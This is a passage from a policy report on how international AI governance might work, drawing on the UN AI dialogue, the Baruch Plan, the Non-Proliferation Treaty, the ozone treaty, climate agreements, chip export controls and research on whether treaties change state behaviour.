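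The organisers had also invited written submissions and received 1,532. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. Only governments ranked capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, as their first priority. Most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

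The session's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, ended it with a summary that governments did not negotiate. The UN says this let every country take part on an equal footing. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, notes that the lack of negotiation also reduces the summary's political weight.

Comparing what campaigners asked for with what the co-chairs wrote gives a rough measure of influence. In late July, five civil society coalitions used the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) to ask that the summary adopt a precautionary approach and call for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance. According to the UN, the summary released in September identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gap between countries, human rights and the protection of children,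 and the need for cooperation. These areas include human rights but not precaution or bans. They also omit safety, which most non-governmental groups had ranked first.

The co-chairs could hardly report agreement where governments disagreed, and governments disagreed even about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. An NGO could not have resolved that disagreement in two days in Geneva, even with good arguments.

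The coalitions also complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation at the meeting, and that outsiders had few chances to talk directly with governments. They asked the UN to help people from developing countries get visas and to confirm speakers properly. Some NGOs did have prominent roles, including the Association for Progressive Communications, a network with members in more than 60 countries, which gave a keynote speech in the closing discussions (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). But Aneja and Gupta argue that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not remove the power differences between them, and they want formal ways for civil society's evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities.

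Outsiders may have less say in the next stage. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must also hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the result will feed into a UN review in September. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to take account of other stakeholders' contributions, but only governments will negotiate the text. Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues likewise found elsewhere that outsiders had more access to discussions than to decisions.

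### Open letters and resignations

People without a seat in any forum can still put pressure on developers. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, but no leading developer did. Letters in 2026 have had little more visible effect. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming their subject, but OpenAI published more such results in October and November.

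Resignations attract attention because the people who leave know how the companies work. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public concern rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". The White House Accord followed Coxon's resignation within weeks, but it also followed OpenAI's security incidents, so it is hard to say how much the resignation contributed to it.

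Staff have had more success when many of them acted together on a specific demand. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, though other companies took over the work. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within days, and most of the board left.

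In both cases the employees could withhold something the company needed, which outside campaigners usually cannot do. But the OpenAI staff used that power to defeat a non-profit board that was meant to oversee the company in the public interest, so pressure from employees will not always favour caution. Employees may also lose some of this power, because developers will have less to fear from a walkout if AI does more of the research at frontier companies, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it already does.

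## Why do states join, and why do they leave?

No state has to join a treaty, so the governments that write one must offer something worth having or put those that stay out at a disadvantage. The first attempt to do this for nuclear technology failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Governments could do only harmless work, such as medical research, and would need a licence from the authority to do it.

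### Why the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would first take over mines and plants and send inspectors everywhere. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after that. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep its veto.

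A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

In a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They had grounds to, because Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built a bomb, while American scientists would have kept their knowledge after dismantling theirs. If the arrangement had collapsed, only the United States could have rearmed quickly. Other studies in the same review also attribute the plan's failure to secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any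 offer.

Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A worldwide freeze on training larger models, for example, would keep American developers ahead for as long as it lasted, and China could object in almost the same words Gromyko used.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT required much less of the strongest states. Its five recognised nuclear powers are the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties give up the bomb and accept inspections. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that already have it promise to help them. Every party also promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

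According to Boudreaux and colleagues, this bargain became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty required neither of them to give up a weapon immediately. They argue that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like and what each would gain from restraint.

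Export controls let suppliers refuse to sell peaceful nuclear technology. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. Since 1992, they have required any buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers to let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. A country that keeps some of its nuclear work secret therefore finds it hard to buy a power reactor.

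In 2008, the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt India, which could then buy foreign reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons. Supporters pointed to India's good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. But countries that had given up the bomb in exchange for the same access had reason to feel cheated. The exemption also showed that a large enough customer might not need to join.

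Some countries cared more about military protection than about reactors. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, though the NPT itself contains no promise to defend anyone. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a French plant that could have given it plutonium. Its guarantee gave the United States protection it could threaten to withhold, and American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

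Ukraine received a weaker promise. When it became independent, it had about 1,900 Soviet long-range warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up and joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect its borders, but not to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, so governments asked to give up a powerful technology now have a reason to distrust such promises.

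North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which allows a state to leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It had joined in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN then imposed sanctions, but they could not undo what North Korean scientists had already learned.

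### The 2026 review conference

States without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The United States and Russia held about 90% of the world's warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The world total is far below its peak of roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the reduction came from deals between the two countries, and the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

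Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the latest failure mainly to one sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted that criticism of Iran stay in the text. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

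The five recognised nuclear powers disagree about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version no longer described disarmament as urgent, and it dropped the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension, which the parties agreed in 1995, does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. When the conference's president tried to save at least an agreement on improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

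The treaty's obligations remain in force, and no party left because of the failure. The treaty discourages members' neighbours from building bombs, so most members still gain from it even if the five nuclear powers never disarm. But they can do little to enforce a disarmament promise that sets no date or amount. An AI treaty that asked most countries to give up frontier development in return for a vague share of its benefits would probably cause the same resentment.

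### Trade limits and money in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol gives countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that don't. From 1990, its parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to those countries or import from them refrigerators, car air conditioners and certain other products that contained CFCs. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans only if the parties found that it was following the treaty's limits anyway.

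The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade limits changed what each country wanted to do. Suppose 100 identical countries trade the chemicals and related products with one another. Each pair's trade is worth $1 million a year to each side, and replacing CFCs costs a country $30 million a year more than it gains from its own cuts. Without trade limits, every country does best by staying out. With them, members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, the results for the next one are, in millions of dollars:

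Join: *k* − 30

Stay out: 99 − *k*

A country does better to join once *k* reaches 65, when it gets $35 million inside and $34 million outside. Below that number it does better to wait, and above it each further member makes staying out less attractive. The difficulty is reaching the tipping point. The protocol addressed this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

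Barrett also stressed that a threat works only if countries would want to carry it out. Many trade sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but the ozone treaty's trade limits benefited members by stopping companies from moving CFC production to a non-member country and selling the products back.

Poorer countries also needed money. China and India, which expected many of their people to buy their first refrigerators, would not join without financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of using substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the example, if the fund covered $20 million of a country's $30 million cost, the country would gain from joining once 55 others had done so, ten fewer than without the fund. Donor and recipient countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive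 committee, and neither side can spend the money without some support from the other.

The parties agree on the fund's budget every three years. For 2024–2026 it was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is little more than half of the lowest estimate by the treaty's technology panel, which put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*.

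It is hard to tell how much the trade limits and the fund each contributed to the treaty's membership. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, a year before the ban on products took effect, which fits Barrett's argument. The argument about money fits China and India better. The combination suited different countries, since rich exporters had more to fear from losing trade and poor importers had more to gain from the fund.

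### Paris and the American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement attracted members by letting each government set its own emissions target, although it has neither a trade ban nor a fund that covers each poorer country's full extra costs. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, had set binding targets for industrialised countries. In 2011 Canada was on course to miss its target and announced that it would leave. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Under the Paris Agreement, a government in that position can stay and miss its target without a penalty.

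The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 and returned three months later under President Biden. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026).

On 7 January 2026, President Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, on the grounds that they "no longer serve American interests" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The list included the IPCC and the UNFCCC, which no country had ever left. The next day the Treasury gave notice that the United States was leaving the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and giving up its board seat. That exit took effect immediately, according to the Green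 Climate Fund (2026).

Leaving the UNFCCC takes a year. The US withdrawal began on 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, though it has stopped sending delegations, reporting its emissions and paying its share of the budget. The IPCC has no formal exit process, so a government leaves by no longer taking part.

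A later president may find it harder to rejoin the UNFCCC than the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that approval still counts. Several told Carbon Brief that a president could rejoin without another vote (*What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, 2026). Depledge thinks rejoining would require a new two-thirds majority and sees no way for the United States to return.

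The Trump administration rejected the aim of the Paris Agreement, and the United States lost no trade by leaving. The country also still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. Self-set targets do not explain the exit, because the administration could have stayed and announced a very weak target. André Corrêa do Lago, who presided over COP30, pointed out in November that no other country had followed the United States out of either treaty. That may be weak evidence of how strongly the Paris Agreement holds its members, since governments that do not want to cut emissions can stay without doing so.

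The United States has stayed in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. In November, allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* listed the 22 parties to the protocol that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment, and the United States was not among them. From 2033, the amendment bans its members from trading hydrofluorocarbons with countries outside it. That would give the United States a reason to stay, as would the fact that American chemical companies make the replacements. But the ozone treaty also attracts much less political hostility in the United States than climate policy does, so comparing the two is not a clean test of whether trade limits keep states in a treaty.

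The United States also stayed in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and opposed a climate measure as a member. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs on countries that supported a plan to cut ships' emissions, and visa restrictions on their negotiators. The IMO postponed its decision. Other countries could have applied the new rules to American ships in their ports even if the United States had left, so it had more to gain by staying and blocking the plan. A powerful state can therefore oppose a regime with the same tools that members use to build one.

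### Standards and the pull of the market

ISO and IEC do not need trade bans to get companies to follow their standards, because companies that ignore a common standard may lose customers anyway. A manufacturer of electrical equipment can have a product tested once under an IEC scheme and use the certificate to seek approval in more than 50 countries. The manufacturer's national standards body pays to belong to the IEC partly so that its experts can influence the tests. If the body left, the country's exporters would still have to pass those tests.

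The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, but its national standards body stayed in CEN and CENELEC because British companies still sell to the EU and want a say in the standards they have to meet there. Foreign AI developers that sell in the EU are in a similar position under the AI Act, whatever their own governments think of it.

### Chips for Peace

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing an AI agreement could offer or withhold. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a club of countries led by the United States and its allies. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, the 1953 programme in which President Eisenhower offered other countries help with nuclear energy. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and together restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that did not join.

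In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described a stricter version called the Secure Chips Agreement. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Belfield argued that the chip trade would be easier to control than nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country refused by one of these suppliers would therefore have few or no others to buy from.

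The same concentration lets one government undo the arrangement by changing its mind. When O'Keefe and Belfield wrote, the United States was tightening its limits on chip sales to China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to a club. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, and most other countries could buy them up to a limit, with more allowed for data centres that met security conditions. China and other rivals could buy almost none.

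The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would cancel the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In July, Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models. In December, he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had been able to sell in China until then. In January 2026, the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider sales of such chips to China case by case.

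Under these policies, the United States used chips to win customers, revenue and allies, and did not require buyers' governments to regulate frontier AI. Barrett would have expected this difference from the ozone case. A ban on CFC trade protected members' industries from cheaper production abroad, whereas a ban on chip sales costs the seller money. Nvidia argued that such bans would also encourage China to develop its own chips, after which the threat of a ban would be less effective.

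### If the leading producer stays out

Trade limits would work even less well if the United States, as the leading producer, refused to join an AI treaty. Suppose American companies supply 80% of the advanced chips a country wants and companies in treaty countries supply the rest. If the treaty bans chip trade with outsiders, a country that joins loses 80% of its supply, while one that stays out loses only 20%. The ban then gives countries a reason to stay out, the reverse of Barrett's tipping point. If the treaty allows trade with outsiders, countries lose no chips by staying out.

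The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory put pressure on the United States by withholding ASML's machines and TSMC's chips, but they are unlikely to try. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where the company sells them, and Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. Withholding the machines and chips would also hurt the two countries' own most important companies.

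Access to AI models has a similar problem, because their developers control it. A developer can cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. The threat of losing access can last longer than the offer of a reactor, because the customer never receives the model itself. But a treaty could use this threat only if the developers or their governments agreed, and the threat fails when customers can download a comparable model for free.

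Technical help, the first priority of governments at the UN Dialogue, depends less on the United States, because other rich countries could pay for some of it. A fund like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund could cover the costs of joining an AI agreement, such as training inspectors, setting up a testing laboratory and running an office for incident reports. It could not pay for every member to develop frontier AI. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the infrastructure for a leading training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, several hundred times the Multilateral Fund's latest budget.

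None of this gives the United States or China much reason to join. They would have to want something from each other, as the superpowers did when they negotiated the NPT. Each might accept limits on its own most dangerous systems if it could be sure the other was doing the same, or if both feared that a terrorist group would get hold of such systems. Access to chips could be part of the deal for China, which wants better ones than it can make, but it would offer little to the United States, which already has them.

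Until then, the strongest incentive that other countries control is access to their own markets. If the EU, Japan, India and Brazil all required the same safety test, American developers would have a commercial reason to pass it even without Washington's consent. The IMO dispute suggests that the US government might respond with tariffs, which a group of governments with large markets could resist better than any one of them alone. But such a requirement, like the AI Act, might not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

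## Have these regimes changed what states and companies do?

Keeping states in a treaty is useful only if membership changes what they do, and that is hard to establish. Governments help write treaties and choose which to join, and many commit only to what they already intended to do. High compliance can mean that a treaty works or that it required very little.

### Why good compliance proves little

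Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) set out this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to legal scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The Chayeses had observed that most states keep most of their treaty promises, even though other states rarely punish a breach. They concluded that breaches come mainly from unclear rules and weak administrations, so help works better than threats.

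Downs and colleagues largely accepted that states comply with most treaties, but not that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They judged a treaty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by breaking it. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment must be to cancel that gain. The good record of shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that deep ones can do without enforcement.

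Suppose 60 of 100 countries join a treaty that limits factory pollution. Of these members, 57 (95%) stay under the limit, compared with 10 of the 40 outsiders (25%). The gap of 70 percentage points looks like a triumph. But if 54 of the members (90%) would have stayed under the limit anyway, it breaks down like this:

observed gap = effect of the treaty + difference that existed already

70 = (95 − 90) + (90 − 25) = 5 + 65

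Researchers can observe how often states that accepted a rule comply with it, and how often other states act the same way. But they have to estimate how often the first group would have complied without accepting the rule, and their results depend heavily on how they do it. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Five years later, Jana von Stein accounted for governments' reasons for accepting the rule, and most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used another method and still found an effect.

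### The average treaty

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining separate estimates.

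Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security mostly did not. Some results suggested harm. For example, Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour.

Enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed likely to improve results outside trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, recommends it for that reason. The finding fits what Downs and colleagues expected. It may also explain why trade and finance treaties are exceptions, since a government that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return.

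But "enforcement" can cover very different things. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, an earlier protocol for a review of this kind, planned to group fines and legal penalties with "naming and shaming". Under that definition, even the Paris Agreement's non-punitive committee might count. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly by getting governments to accept a norm, rather than through slower legal processes. This would be somewhat surprising if penalties were the main reason they succeeded.

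Such an average has other weaknesses. Researchers study treaties for which they can get data, so the treaties covered by the 224 studies are not a fair sample of the world's 250,000. Pooling studies also does not remove the selection problem from those that had it.

A treaty can also appear to fail because of how its effects are measured. Many researchers had found that governments that ratified human rights treaties treated people no better, or even worse. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter over the decades and recorded abuses they would once have missed. After he corrected for this, governments that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better records than those that had not. His criticism applies to much of the human rights research that a review like Hoffman's has to rely on.

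The review is still good evidence against assuming that a treaty will work because governments have signed it, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular treaty.

### How many countries got the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

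Fewer countries have built their first nuclear weapon since the NPT took effect in 1970. Six had done so by then, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. That is about one every four years from 1945. In the 56 years since, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built one, or one country every 14 years. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

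None of this shows that the treaty caused the slowdown. Kennedy was giving a warning, and many of the countries he had in mind could build a bomb but had not decided to. The countries that most wanted a bomb also had 25 years to get one before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, as one would expect if countries mainly chose whether to join based on what they already intended.

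In CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), Danny Bressler makes the case for the treaty by pointing out that in 50 years, no country had produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes as members, which weakens this record but also shows that some members were interested in the bomb.

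Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with non-members that were similarly willing. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This may be because inspections reduce each country's uncertainty about its neighbours, or because a treaty strengthens those inside a government who oppose a weapons programme.

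Other researchers have reached different results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies with conflicting findings, and discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all. There are good reasons to doubt that they can. Almost every country belongs to the treaty, so there are few outsiders to compare with members, and those few are unusual. A country's record on trade or environmental treaties may also reveal little about how much it wants a bomb. And the treaty may have restrained outsiders too, by making nuclear exports harder to buy. If so, comparing members with outsiders would understate its effect.

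American pressure is the main rival explanation. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that after the United States passed laws in the late 1970s to cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb, those that depended on American support mostly stopped trying. But the NPT made this pressure easier to apply, since inspectors supplied evidence and the target had usually promised not to build a bomb. The treaty probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many countries it stopped or how well it would have worked without a superpower's support.

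### Ozone and greenhouse gases

The ozone treaty has the best measured results. Its parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The chemicals stay in the air for decades, so their effect fades slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that since about 2000 their level over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The 2022 UN assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

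The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather from year to year, so a better measure of the treaty's success is how much larger the hole would have been with more ozone-depleting chemicals in the air. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong polar winds trapped cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, a long-time leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of these chemicals were still as high as in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). That would have been 10% to 19% above the actual peak of 10.5 million square miles.

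Air measurements have also exposed companies' violations that were missing from governments' own reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, had risen since 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

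Similarly, scientists still find more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 the treaty's parties asked for more research and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. The treaty's production limits also exempt feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

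The climate figures are much worse. Greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest report on the "emissions gap". The gap is between what governments have pledged and what their temperature goals require. To keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as still possible, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Governments' pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 11% to 15%. That would leave a gap in 2035 of 16 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion for staying below 2°C, according to the programme's own summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

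A treaty that misses its goal may still have lowered emissions. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Ten more years at the earlier rate would have made 2025 emissions about 9% higher, at roughly 64 billion tonnes. The UN Environment Programme credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projections of future warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The projections were between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. The latest is 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

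The Paris Agreement's effect on emissions is hard to measure. The pandemic, slower growth in China's heavy industry and cheaper solar power also held emissions down, and some of the drop in projections comes from changes in how researchers make them. Nearly every country joined the agreement at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of non-members for comparison.

Studies can show more about the effects of national climate policies than about the effects of treaties. The UN's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). A stricter 2024 study by Annika Stechemesser and colleagues looked only for large, sudden drops in emissions across 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63. Neither result shows which of these policies governments would have adopted without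 a treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol's effects are easier to study because only some countries had binding targets, so researchers can compare them with the rest. Kyoto also illustrates the worry of Downs and colleagues that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. All 36 countries that took full part in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and made up the difference with credits from other countries. Russia and Ukraine met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. The count leaves out the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which withdrew.

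In 2012, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated Kyoto's effect on emissions. To separate it from countries' existing willingness to cut, they used membership of the International Criminal Court, which indicates a willingness to join treaties but should not affect emissions. A Kyoto target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. It did not lower the emissions caused by what its people consumed, because the country imported more goods from countries without targets. The treaty may therefore have moved emissions abroad without reducing the world's total, a problem the ozone treaty addressed with trade limits.

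Their result depends on an assumption that is open to question, since governments that support international courts may also favour greener policies at home. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) instead compared each large emitter with a weighted mix of countries without targets, and found very little evidence that Kyoto had cut emissions.

### Do certified factories pollute less?

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, requires certified companies to set their own goals and procedures but does not limit pollution. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their air pollution more than the others did, after allowing for their past emissions and record with regulators. In Mexico, however, Allen Blackman (2012) used data on more than 80,000 facilities and found no large, lasting effect of certification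 on whether they obeyed environmental law.

Blackman also found that plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek a certificate. Selection can therefore make a standard look worse than it is, as well as better, because companies in trouble may sign up to repair their reputation. Similarly, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, might indicate a careful developer or one that has just had an embarrassing incident.

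Outside checks and a strong regulator probably explain part of the difference between studies. Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates have to pass audits, and those in the American study also faced an agency that could fine them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, originally had neither outside audits nor penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The code may have let members share a good reputation they had not earned.

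### Does it help to involve more kinds of actor?

The largest test of mixed participation followed the 2002 UN summit in Johannesburg, where governments promoted voluntary partnerships with companies, NGOs and international organisations to achieve what treaties had not. More than 300 partnerships registered with the UN over the following years. In *Public–Private Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2012), Philipp Pattberg and colleagues compared what each had promised with what it produced.

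About 38% of the partnerships were inactive or had no measurable output. Another 26% were active, but not in the work they had announced. A partnership for clean water might, for example, have held conferences without connecting anyone to a supply. Only about a third did work that even partly matched their goals. These figures measure activity, so the share that improved anyone's life may be lower.

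The partnerships failed because joining required almost nothing, the UN did little to check on them, and many had no staff or budget of their own, not because they had too many kinds of member. A related study of energy partnerships by Kacper Szulecki, Pattberg and Frank Biermann (2011) found that the better organised ones, with features such as a secretariat and clear rules, tended to deliver more.

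Evidence from environmental decisions within countries is more encouraging. Jens Newig and colleagues (2023) coded 305 published case studies, mostly from North America and Europe, of decisions such as how to manage a river or where to put a waste plant. Participation usually led to decisions that protected the environment better, particularly where participants had real power over the outcome. However, officials may have shared power mainly where they expected agreement, and neighbours deciding about a river have more in common than governments and companies negotiating internationally.

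Involving more kinds of participants does not seem to improve results by itself. They need a defined task, the means to carry it out and some influence over the decision. The ozone treaty's technical committees had all three, whereas many of the Johannesburg partnerships largely lacked them.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

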